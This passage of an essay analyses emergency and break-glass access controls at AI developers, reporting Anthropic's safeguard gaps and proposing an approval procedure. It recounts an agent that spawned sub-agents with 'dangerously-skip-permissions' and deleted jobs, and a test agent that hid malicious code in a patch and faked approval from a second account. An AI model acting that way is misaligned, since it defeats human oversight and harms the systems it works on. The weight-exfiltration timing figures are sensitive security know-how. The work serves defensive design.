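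It also helps to agree in advance on what justifies a stop. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools properly means testing other models, as Anthropic did over the following weeks. The scale therefore seems better suited to approving a restart than to the engineer's first decision, which needs a simpler criterion.

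The Fable case also suggests that an outsider could get a competitor's model taken offline without breaking into anything, if a plausible report to the right official is enough. There is no evidence that Amazon intended this, and it had also notified Anthropic. But anyone with the power to order a stop becomes a target for people who would benefit from one. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick during the suspension, called the action a significant new application of export controls that raised important questions for the wider industry. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

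### How a rollback can do harm

A rollback stops one version of a model and deploys an older one. The case for letting one person stop a model doesn't cover the deployment, which is safe for one person to order only if the older version is still fit to use.

Fable 5 shows how an older version can stop being safe to restore. The filters of 9 June had passed Anthropic's checks, so they formally counted as an earlier approved version. But since 1 July, restoring them would reopen the gap that Amazon found. An insider who wanted to do this could truthfully say that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests, and on a busy day customers may well be complaining about it. A reviewer who checked only the stated reason would find it accurate.

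Removing the filters altogether would be much worse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so removing Fable's filters would give the public abilities close to those that Anthropic reserved for a few trusted organizations, without anyone copying weights or deploying a new model. For a model like this, permission to loosen the filters should be more strictly protected than permission to switch the model off.

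A developer can guard against this by removing a version from the approved list as soon as someone finds a serious weakness in it. It can also keep the model, the prompt and the filters separate, so that rolling back the model leaves the newest filters in place. But the older model may never have run with the newer filters. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The developer should therefore test the older model with the current filters before an emergency, and repeat the test whenever the filters change.

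A malicious or hasty rollback can also cause an outage. OpenAI spread its replacement of GPT-4o over a day to keep the service stable. Someone who forced the same change on every server at once, or switched back and forth between two versions, might take the whole service down while appearing to repair it. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 began when staff used an emergency control in good faith. The deployment system can enforce a gradual pace no matter who requests the change, and it can require a second person's approval for a second rollback on the same day.

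People may take weeks to notice weaker filters, compared with minutes for an outage. The alert for a rollback should therefore list the protections that the older version lacks. Someone told at 3 a.m. only that a colleague has restored last month's version has no reason to investigate right away.

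## Model weights and exceptions to approval at AI developers

An engineer can take an assistant offline, rewrite its prompt or restore an older version without reading the model weights. Other work, such as continuing to train a model or repairing the storage that holds it, does require the weights and normally needs someone's approval. Little is public about what happens when access is urgent and nobody can approve it. Anthropic has described its ordinary approval rule and has since disclosed several cases in which other safeguards failed to cover people or software. These cases show how exceptions arise at an AI developer and how long they can last, although none was an emergency or involved stolen weights.

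### Two-party control

The rule appears in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, a report released with the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons.

An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission ends automatically after a limited period.

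A thief who steals a password still needs the physical key and has to deceive a colleague into approving the access. Automatic expiry prevents the kind of leftover permission that helped thieves empty the Ronin bridge. Anthropic adds that the control makes monitoring easier. If, for example, 200 employees sometimes need the weights but only three have permission on a given afternoon, the security team can watch those three closely and treat access by anyone else as an alarm.

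Anthropic doesn't say how long a permission lasts or who may approve one, so an outsider can't tell whether a vice president could get approval from someone on their own staff. It is also unclear whether the second party approves a particular operation, as with Google's safe proxies, or only grants the requester access.

The report describes no emergency version of two-party control. Anthropic may have one and keep it private, since a published description would help a thief decide whose key to steal. It might also have decided against one, and there is a good argument for that choice. Staff can stop a harmful model without access to its weights, so an engineer who can't find an approver at 3 a.m. probably loses a night of training or repairs, which is expensive but not dangerous. Adding approvers in other time zones would shorten the wait without letting anyone act alone.

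The approval system can fail, and someone has to be able to repair it. Google keeps offline keys for lockouts. At a company with no such arrangement, the engineers who maintain the approval system may be able to give themselves access while they repair it, which would be a form of emergency access that no policy covers.

### Exceptions that Anthropic was still closing

Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work at the end of the same report. It also wanted better metrics to make sure staff resolved exceptions on time. In corporate security, an exception is usually a recorded permission for a team or system not to follow a rule, perhaps because old software can't support it. A bypass can be a path that someone built on purpose or a flaw that someone found.

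Anthropic had introduced more than 100 new controls and didn't specify which of them had exceptions. The phrase might cover a way to reach the weights without a second person, or only laptops that couldn't run the new security software. It does show that Anthropic knew its rules had gaps when it declared them in force. Such gaps are normal in a large security programme, and the company deserves credit for admitting them. The promise about timing matters more than the number of gaps, because an exception with no end date amounts to standing access.

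Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large, so a low enough limit makes stealing them slow and gives security staff time to notice. In May 2025 the company called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights undetected. Unlike approval, a bandwidth limit still works after someone has deceived the approver. But staff presumably have legitimate reasons to move weights, such as setting up a new data center, so someone has to be able to raise the limit. An exception to the limit therefore needs as much protection as an exception to approval.

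Anthropic's weights are also stored on cloud providers' computers, because these companies serve its models to their own customers. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access to model deployments. A cloud provider may well have emergency administrator accounts. If one of these accounts could reach the stored weights, its use would bypass Anthropic's second approver, and Anthropic might learn of the access only if the provider passed on the alert.

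### The employees outside the threat model

Anthropic classifies insiders by the access they have. Two-party control applies to any employee who needs the weights, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 protections would stop such an employee from stealing them.

| Employee | Anthropic's term | Do ASL-3 protections aim to stop this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights | Basic insider | Yes |
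| Can request time-limited access | Sophisticated insider | No |
| Has persistent access | Sophisticated insider | No |
| Works for a foreign state | State-compromised insider | No |

The first three rows classify employees by their access to the weights, not by their skill. A careless engineer who can request the weights for an hour counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as basic. The threat model therefore excludes everyone who can get the weights through two-party control. Requiring a second signature may still stop some of them, such as an employee who can't think of a plausible reason for access. It protects much less against an employee who requests access for a real job and then copies more than the job requires.

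Anthropic may have included the category of employees with persistent access only for completeness, or some employees may have had persistent access in 2025 to systems that process weights. Anyone who did might not have needed break-glass access to act alone.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security isn't meant to stop the most capable state-backed attackers, including those who recruit insiders, because Anthropic expects tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning is fair for a state that already has weapons laboratories, but not for a resentful engineer who would sell the weights to the highest bidder, since the model might help the buyer a great deal. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

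These insiders were still out of scope in August 2026, when Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of its models and safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, lists ten controls that protect the weights. Two-party approval, bandwidth limits and hardware keys are still among them. Administrators with powerful cloud accounts also have to prove their identity again every hour, and the system rejects their commands if they come from an unapproved location. Both measures make a stolen login less useful, but an employee at an approved location can satisfy them.

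Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not say which six controls have them. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the approval rule has no exceptions. Hiding the details is sensible if they describe a gap that an attacker could use. Anthropic could still have named the six controls, or had an outside auditor confirm that none of the caveats lets one person reach the weights alone.

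The sharpest criticism of the weight protections comes from thezvi (2026), a blogger who follows the AI companies closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he objects that Anthropic still uses ASL-3 security although it now has an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and whose theft would be extremely bad. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently withstand sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks.

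That is probably true, but it mainly answers a complaint that Anthropic is worse than its competitors. The objection is that the model has become more valuable while the protections still aim to stop the same list of people. Anthropic accepts part of this. It expects thieves to have more reason to steal weights as it closes easier routes to a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly.

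### A flag that switched off filters and their logs

AI developers pay large numbers of people to converse with their models and rate the answers, then train on the results. Anthropic finds many of these people through outside vendors and gives them access through what it calls human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the Risk Report, reports that the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people with this access produced around 133 million exchanges.

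The cause was a setting attached to the traffic, a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and the system from logging what the filters would have flagged. The conversations were still stored, but no dangerous request on the platforms reached a reviewer.

This was an exemption from safeguards, not break-glass access to weights. The contractors could talk to the models but couldn't copy them. There was no emergency, nobody invoked the exemption, and most contractors presumably didn't know the filters were off. The exemption lasted eleven months, whereas a break-glass system would have alerted someone on the first day and withdrawn it soon afterwards.

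Anthropic already had a better way to exempt people from its filters. In the month the gap began, it said that trusted organizations could be exempted from particular filters after it had checked their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It would keep monitoring them and could switch the filters back on. The contractors got a broader exemption with far less scrutiny. The vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

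### What the later search could find

Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to read what people had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The breakdown of that total is based on details from The Next Web, with the middle figure calculated by subtraction.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Transcripts | Transcripts that staff reportedly read |
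|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| People doing red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

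The result is more reassuring about casual misuse than about someone who had planned ahead, since a contractor who simply asked for help with a weapon would probably be among the 62. Anthropic thinks a red-teaming job would have suited someone who planned ahead, because dangerous questions are part of the work. If the random 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, staff read only about 8% of that group, and a single malicious transcript in it would have had a 92% chance of going unread. At ten minutes each, one person could have read all 378 in about eight working days.

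The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are a similar blind spot. Staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology when they test filters, and most or all of these transcripts were surely legitimate, but a review of insiders still has to check why they asked.

The argument from short conversations also has a weakness, because the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the period, enough to spread a long project over many brief conversations. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models because a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. Reviewing the contractors' transcripts one at a time would miss such a project, but grouping them by person might catch it.

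thezvi doubts that a short conversation is safe in the first place. Someone building a weapon may be stuck on a single problem, and one good answer might be enough to solve it. Anthropic's view is that most of the help a model could give involves long processes and repeated questions, which it bases on consultations with biosecurity experts. Both could be right about different attackers, but the experts' view seems the better guide to the typical one, who is likely to be stuck on more than one thing.

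Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its first Risk Report, from February 2026, which had ignored the feedback platforms while the gap was still open. It now rates the risk from its models at that time as low instead of very low. thezvi agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the main worry, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect enormous numbers of people.

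A simple test might have found this one in a day: enter a request that the filters should block into each platform, then check that they blocked it and that the log recorded it. The absence of flags was also a clue, because the platforms handled nearly three million exchanges a week, some from people whose job was to ask dangerous questions. An alert that fires when a busy system produces no flags would have drawn attention to the problem.

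Building the flag as two separate settings, one for blocking and one for logging, would have helped even more. Staff who test a model may need to see answers that the filters would block, but they don't need to stop recording what the filters detect. If the flag had left the logging on, reviewers would have seen the first flagged contractor in May 2025 and could have asked why nothing had blocked the answer.

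The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That doesn't show that other developers have fewer gaps, since a company that hasn't looked for gaps would have none to report. Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same ones.

### The stolen API key

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem on the feedback platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and it ran without the filters that block biological content.

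Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of receiving a tip and fixed the flaw the same day. By then, the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable through it for about two weeks. As at Ronin, an outsider noticed the access before the company's own monitoring detected it.

Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic ended the contractors' access to the models by cancelling the key. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the models indefinitely.

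The contractors could still have kept the answers. thezvi thinks it unlikely that anyone used the key for biological weapons and worries more about distillation, or training another model on the first one's answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as the scale of a successful distillation attack, if they make the other model measurably better. A program could collect that many in two weeks by starting a conversation every two minutes. No public evidence shows that the contractors did so, but the possibility is a reason for companies to limit how much each key can be used, in addition to being able to cancel it quickly.

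### Agents that skip approval

Employees at AI developers increasingly give tasks to AI agents, which run commands on the company's computers. An agent normally has to ask the employee for permission before a risky step, so the employee acts as its second approver. The Risk Report describes a case in which nobody was asked for permission.

ai.rud.is recounts that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". One of these deleted a large number of jobs that were running there. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents were covered by its monitoring.

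The option let the agent delete jobs without approval. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but a gap in monitoring left no record to check this against. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from acting without permission. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all the work on its most sensitive computers.

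The option's name is a warning, like the headline on a hospital's break-glass screen, but a warning works only if someone reads it when the option is used. Here a person had written the instructions earlier, and an agent followed them without anyone rereading them. An option that removes approval should therefore expire, and it shouldn't work on computers where monitoring is off.

An agent might also supply the second approval itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorized action against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent submitted a genuine repair to an open-source project with malicious code hidden in it. It then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Anthropic's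 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5, which carried out most of the unauthorized actions, was intentionally running without its cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The trick worked like the Ronin theft, in which software counted signatures without checking who controlled them. Anthropic's requirement for a physical key makes this harder when someone requests weights, because an agent can't plug in a key. The key may be less of an obstacle if a person has already logged in and left the agent working in the same session. A developer should therefore ask for the key again at the moment of approval and require a person to provide it. Anthropic calls its second approver a "second party" and refers to "peer review", terms that suggest a human colleague but don't explicitly require one.

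### Rules that reach the chief executive

A second approver offers little protection if the requester can dismiss them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, addresses this by recommending that developers be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access wouldn't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring that stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

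The recommendation is for the whole industry and applies only once AI systems can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged in August that it hadn't reached this point. Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi, on a test of diagnosing past problems from inside the company. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

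Anthropic also says that it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to build strong protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has made a separate set of commitments for when it can be confident that its competitors are following the recommendations too.

This argument is reasonable for measures that would slow a company down considerably. For that level of AI, the same policy recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization, and that would be expensive. The argument is much weaker for a rule that the chief executive can't reach the weights or loosen the filters alone. Following that rule would take a few minutes on the rare occasions when a chief executive needed to do either, and no competitor would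 overtake Anthropic because of it.

Anthropic may already have part of this rule, because its two-party control covers "any employee" who needs the weights, which would include the chief executive. It is unclear from the published wording whether the chief executive could order an exception, choose the approver or have the rule changed. An executive who wanted to misuse the weights would be more likely to do one of these things than to ask for a security key.

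The recommendation also allows "controls and/or monitoring". A control can refuse an executive's request, but monitoring only sends an alert, which has to reach the board or someone outside the company.

### What Anthropic promises on watching insiders

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals last updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic promises progress by 1 January 2027 towards an "eyes on everything" state. It wants complete central records of its critical AI development work, and it wants AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. A second goal is to make many security improvements by 1 July 2027 to protect the weights and the training process from tampering.

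These are goals, not firm commitments, though Anthropic has promised to grade itself on them publicly. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the July target could fall months after AI reaches the level at which Anthropic recommends restraining chief executives.

In the cases above, central records might have shown that the feedback platforms were producing no flags, and they would have let Anthropic check what the agent was trying to delete. They would also make it harder for someone to tamper with the logs of their own theft, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti, provided that the administrators being watched can't edit the records. The public version of the roadmap doesn't specify who can edit the records, who receives the findings or whether they cover executives' actions.

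thezvi has two objections to relying on this kind of monitoring. One is that Anthropic has missed large problems before. In 141,006 test runs, its models had access to the internet that nobody had intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it went back through its records after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic had already set the "eyes on everything" goal when it reported these incidents on 30 July, but it was still working towards it. The incidents therefore don't show that the finished system would fail, though they are a good reason to test it. Anthropic could have trusted staff stage an unapproved request for weights, without warning the people who run the monitoring, and measure how long they take to notice.

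The other objection is that better security addresses the theft of weights, and perhaps misuse inside the company, but not the concentration of power. Someone entitled to decide what the company does with the weights can misuse them without stealing them, and monitoring would record that decision as ordinary business.

Anthropic keeps parts of the roadmap secret, partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections to attackers. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. This access lets many people notice if the company falls short of its goals, but it also means that the secrecy gives no protection against an insider, who can read about the hidden weaknesses.

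People outside the company have so far done little to check any of this. Auditors examined the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report. It didn't do so for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time. Anthropic had Claude review the draft, with access to internal messages and code. According to The Next Web, Claude criticized the company for fully redacting one incident when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted.

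In October Anthropic wrote that it had committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. By 15 December it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support such evaluators, covering their funding, their access and the protection of their independence. These evaluators could receive an alert whenever someone accesses the weights without a second approval, and a chief executive couldn't order them to ignore the alert, but the roadmap doesn't give them that task. If Anthropic paid them and could end the arrangement, they would have the same problem as a charity's outside reviewer whose invoices the administrator approves.

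## A worked emergency procedure for an AI developer

None of the AI developers in the earlier cases has published a procedure showing who may bypass approval, for which actions, and for how long. The procedure below is for a hypothetical developer that runs a public chat assistant. Its headcounts and time limits are guesses that a real company would have to adjust.

The developer has one engineer on call at all hours, ten approvers in several time zones, and a security desk staffed day and night. It also uses an outside monitor, a firm that the board hires and only the board can dismiss. The monitor gets alerts and a copy of the logs straight from the developer's systems. Any approvers in the table are in addition to the person making the request.

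| Action | Who may act alone | Who gets an immediate alert | When access ends | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop serving a model | On-call engineer | Approvers, security desk | Once the model is off | Another team, next working day |
| Restore a version on the approved list | On-call engineer, once a day | Approvers, security desk | Once the rollback starts | Another team, next working day |
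| Change a prompt | On-call engineer, but only to restore an approved prompt; new wording needs one approver | Approvers, security desk | After one change | Another team, next working day |
| Weaken a filter | Nobody; needs two approvers | Security desk, outside monitor | After four hours, when the filter returns to full strength | Outside monitor, within a day |
| Load weights on a new machine | Nobody; needs two approvers | Security desk, outside monitor | After one hour | Outside monitor, within a day |
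| Export weights | Nobody; needs two approvers and a non-executive director | Outside monitor, whole board | After one transfer to a named destination | Outside monitor, before and after |
| Disable logging | Nobody, and no approver can allow it | Outside monitor, if anyone tries or the logs stop | Never granted | Outside monitor, within a day |

The engineer can act alone only to switch a model off or to return to something that other people have already approved. Restarting a stopped model needs an approver, because a mistaken restart can hurt people. The engineer works through a program that, like Google's safe proxies, offers only these operations, and the rollback runs on the ordinary deployment system. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in Google's book, recommends using the regular release system at full speed for emergencies. Staff then use it often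 and don't have to learn an unfamiliar tool during an emergency.

Loading weights on another machine creates one more copy, perhaps on a machine with weaker protection, even if the weights stay inside the company. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting deployed weights and storing them on secure servers, not local devices. When a server fails, the deployment system can load the weights onto a spare that the security team has already checked, so nobody needs to handle the file. The two-approver rule applies to machines that the team hasn't checked.

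No emergency requires the developer to turn off logging. If the log storage fills up or fails, the system can send the records to backup storage.

### How many approvers are enough

Suppose each approver has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes, which is fairly pessimistic for people on a rota. If their absences are independent, the chance that all n of them are unreachable is 0.5ⁿ. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that one failure, such as a broken login service, blocks everyone at once. The chance that nobody can approve becomes

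0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ

| Approvers | Nobody reachable, independent absences only | Nobody reachable, with a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

If absences were independent, a developer with twelve urgent requests a year and six approvers would find nobody available about once every five years. With ten approvers, it would happen about once in 85 years. Including the 1% chance of a shared failure makes it once every seven or eight years, and adding ten more approvers makes almost no difference. The 1% is a guess and is probably too low for the worst emergencies.

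A rota of ten therefore removes most of the reasons for letting one person act alone, because it is no longer a serious problem if some approvers are asleep, on a plane or in a meeting. The shared failure remains, and it calls for a separate way to log in and reach the approvers. The table still lets the engineer stop the model without waiting, because ten more minutes of lethal advice about insulin may injure someone.

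Requests for weights need two approvers. With a rota of ten, at least two will answer within ten minutes 98.9% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a rota of six. If fewer than two answer in that time, the engineer waits.

A large rota gives a dishonest requester more chances to succeed if the requester can choose whom to ask. If each approver has a 2% chance of accepting a false story, someone who can try all ten in turn has an 18% chance of succeeding. The software should therefore choose the approvers, show each one any earlier refusals, and report refused requests to the security desk.

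### Whether an alert can beat a theft

A one-terabyte set of weights is eight trillion bits. Copying it out takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits a second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second.

Suppose the security desk needs five minutes to notice an alert, ten to work out that the transfer is wrong and five to cut it off.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte | Share copied after 20 minutes |
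|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 15% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.5% |

On the fastest connection, the thief finishes about seven minutes before the desk reacts. On the slowest, the desk has plenty of time if someone sees the alert promptly. But if nobody reads it until Monday, a copy that begins at 6 p.m. on Friday finishes at about 4 p.m. on Saturday. The developer should therefore set the speed limit low enough that copying takes longer than its slowest plausible response.

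The limit also has to apply to all outbound traffic combined, because a thief who can open ten connections at 100 megabits per second each needs only 2.2 hours. A thief might also shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, and then copy it over one of those connections in under six hours. A network limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. The security desk should be able to cut off any transfer on its own authority but need approval to resume it. Software can cut off the largest transfers automatically.

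After-the-fact review works well for a stop, a rollback or a restored prompt, because the developer can reverse these. It is only partly effective for a weakened filter, because the reviewer can restore the filter and find out who used the gap but can't take back the answers the model already gave. Review can't recover exported weights, so the developer has to protect them by requiring approval beforehand and by making sure somebody acts on an alert during the transfer.

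### Approval before the emergency

A second person can also approve an action before anyone needs it. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has done this for years with the root key of the domain name system (DNS). DNS answers can carry digital signatures that let a computer check they are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from this single key. ICANN keeps the key in secure hardware at two sites in the United States. Using it normally takes three trusted representatives, volunteers from around the world who travel to one of the sites. Four times a year they hold a ceremony to produce the signatures for a coming quarter.

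On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff went to replace the lock on a safe and found that the safe wouldn't open. Davies (2020) recounts in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days and set off the lock's anti-burglary mechanisms. Davies's notice *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) mentions a fallback site in Virginia, a complete replica of the facility, but ICANN didn't need it and held the ceremony four days late.

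The delay did no harm because the ceremony was for signatures covering April to June. ICANN had nearly seven weeks to spare, so nobody had to consider bypassing the quorum.

The next ceremony was due on 23 April, when the pandemic had stopped most travel. The representatives lived far apart to make collusion harder, and Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency. The facilities' design allowed for a ceremony without the usual representatives, but nobody had properly defined when staff could hold one.

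ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a board resolution passed a week before the ceremony, set out four options in order of preference:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Hold it with representatives based in the United States.
3. Hold it with staff in Los Angeles and the representatives taking part remotely.
4. Stop signing the root altogether, which risked widespread outages.

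More drastic fallbacks required more senior approval. The head of the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremonies could abandon the first option, ICANN's president could abandon the second, and only the board could choose the fourth.

ICANN used the third option. Four representatives sent their credentials to four staff members, and seven people went into the facility, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN kept the later signatures and planned to release them on the usual schedule.

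The two measures carried very different risks. A signature made in advance covers particular keys for a particular period, so its holder can do little else with it, whereas a representative's credential helps to unlock the root key for any purpose. While the plan circulated in March, Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. In another discussion, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a participant worried that staff would be left with a "big pile-o-keys" after the cameras were off.

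That worry was sound, because for a while employees of one organization and its affiliate held enough credentials to meet the quorum, much like Sky Mavis at Ronin. ICANN reduced the risk by giving the credentials to different people, keeping an outside auditor and letting the representatives interrupt by video. ICANN also had a remedy that an AI developer lacks. It can replace the root key if it learns that someone has misused it, so its designers worried mainly about undetected access.

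Advance approval goes wrong when the approver doesn't understand what will happen, or when the approval lasts too long. In April 2026 thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. According to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026), they tricked its security council into approving transactions that would take place weeks later. They used a feature of the Solana blockchain that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone submits it. Before Drift had published a full account, the security company BlockSec wrote that two of the council's five members had signed, and that the thieves held the approvals until the right moment. If the approvals had expired quickly, the thieves would have had to use them soon after the deception or start again.

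### Keeping the rollback list safe

The hypothetical developer approves rollbacks in advance. It keeps a list of permitted rollbacks, and two approvers sign each entry. An entry names an exact combination of model, prompt and filters that the developer has tested together, and it expires after 30 days unless the approvers renew it. At 3 a.m. the engineer can choose an entry but can't alter it, so the second person has already approved the rollback and doesn't need to be woken.

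Someone also has to remove entries that have become unsafe, and Joyner and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One is a deny list of forbidden versions, which is quick to update but grows long. If it leaves gaps, an attacker can go back one permitted version at a time until reaching a vulnerable one. The other is to give each release a security number and refuse to install any release whose number is below a minimum:

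security number of the release ≥ minimum acceptable number

Suppose the developer discovers a jailbreak that works on releases numbered 3 and repairs it in a release numbered 4. Joyner and colleagues would normally leave the minimum at 3 until the repair has proved stable, because security fixes have bugs too. The next release would then raise the minimum to 4, and nobody could go back to 3. Until then, an insider can restore the vulnerable version. That may be acceptable for ordinary software, but a developer whose old filters would help someone build a weapon should raise the minimum at once. If the repair then fails, the developer can stop the model.

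One approver can remove an entry, but restoring it takes two. Removing the last entry also takes two, since an insider who emptied the list would leave the engineer only the option of a full stop. Raising the minimum needs two approvers as well. Joyner and colleagues describe an attacker who briefly controls the release system and sets the minimum to its highest possible value, which blocks every later release until the developer also raises its security number to the maximum.

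Preparation can also make most emergency exports of weights unnecessary. If the developer already keeps an encrypted copy at a second site, it can respond to a fire at the first by unlocking that copy instead of rushing to send a terabyte across the internet. Kühne, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, reports a similar idea for the root key, a standby key stored separately so that one disaster can't disable both. In both cases, the second site has to be protected as well as the first.

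### Two proposals for emergency access to secrets

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) proposes emergency accounts that hold no permissions of their own and can only request powerful access. Several people have to approve the request, the system grants access for a short fixed period, and the security team gets an alert at once. Someone who steals the account's credential can therefore only request access.

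This suits the weights rows of the table. It isn't break-glass access, because nobody acts alone, and it fails when the approval system is down. Microsoft's emergency accounts hold permanent rights for that case. The developer could prepare for such an outage by keeping two hardware keys in separate safes at each site. Different people would be able to open each safe, and repairing the approval system would require both keys. If the developer lost the use of a safe, as ICANN did, staff would have to go to the other site.

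Bistolfi and colleagues offer thin evidence. Their white paper comes from a company promoting its own design for data access, and they didn't test the emergency procedure. They blame a breach at Microsoft on "exactly this type of elevated access", yet elsewhere they describe the account as an old test account that had accumulated privileges. The breach is a good argument against forgotten standing access, but it provides little evidence about emergency accounts.

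*Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) addresses the harder problem of preventing emergency decryption from being done in secret. In its example, a user stores encrypted files with a cloud company and later loses the key. The user has already given the company a tamper-proof token containing the key. The company can use the token to decrypt a file, but only once, and if it does so without permission, the user can detect and prove it.

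When a request arrives, the company alerts the user at a pre-registered address and waits. If the user doesn't object in time, the company treats the silence as permission, since someone who still had the secrets could have used them to refuse. The token decrypts the file and re-encrypts it so that only the requester can read it. It also produces a new encrypted version of the original, marked as opened.

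A dishonest company could hide that version and show the user the old one. Scafuro prevents this by making old versions go stale. In her notation, each encrypted file has the form

Encₖ(mᵢ ‖ tᵢ, T₀, Tᵢ ‖ perm)

where mᵢ is the content, tᵢ the time of the last refresh, T₀ the time when the company first opened any file, Tᵢ the time when it opened this one, and perm the permission it used, with its signature. The token has to refresh every file within each interval I. At time t, the user rejects any file with tᵢ < t − I as stale. If T₀ or Tᵢ shows an opening that the user never allowed, the company's own signature is the proof.

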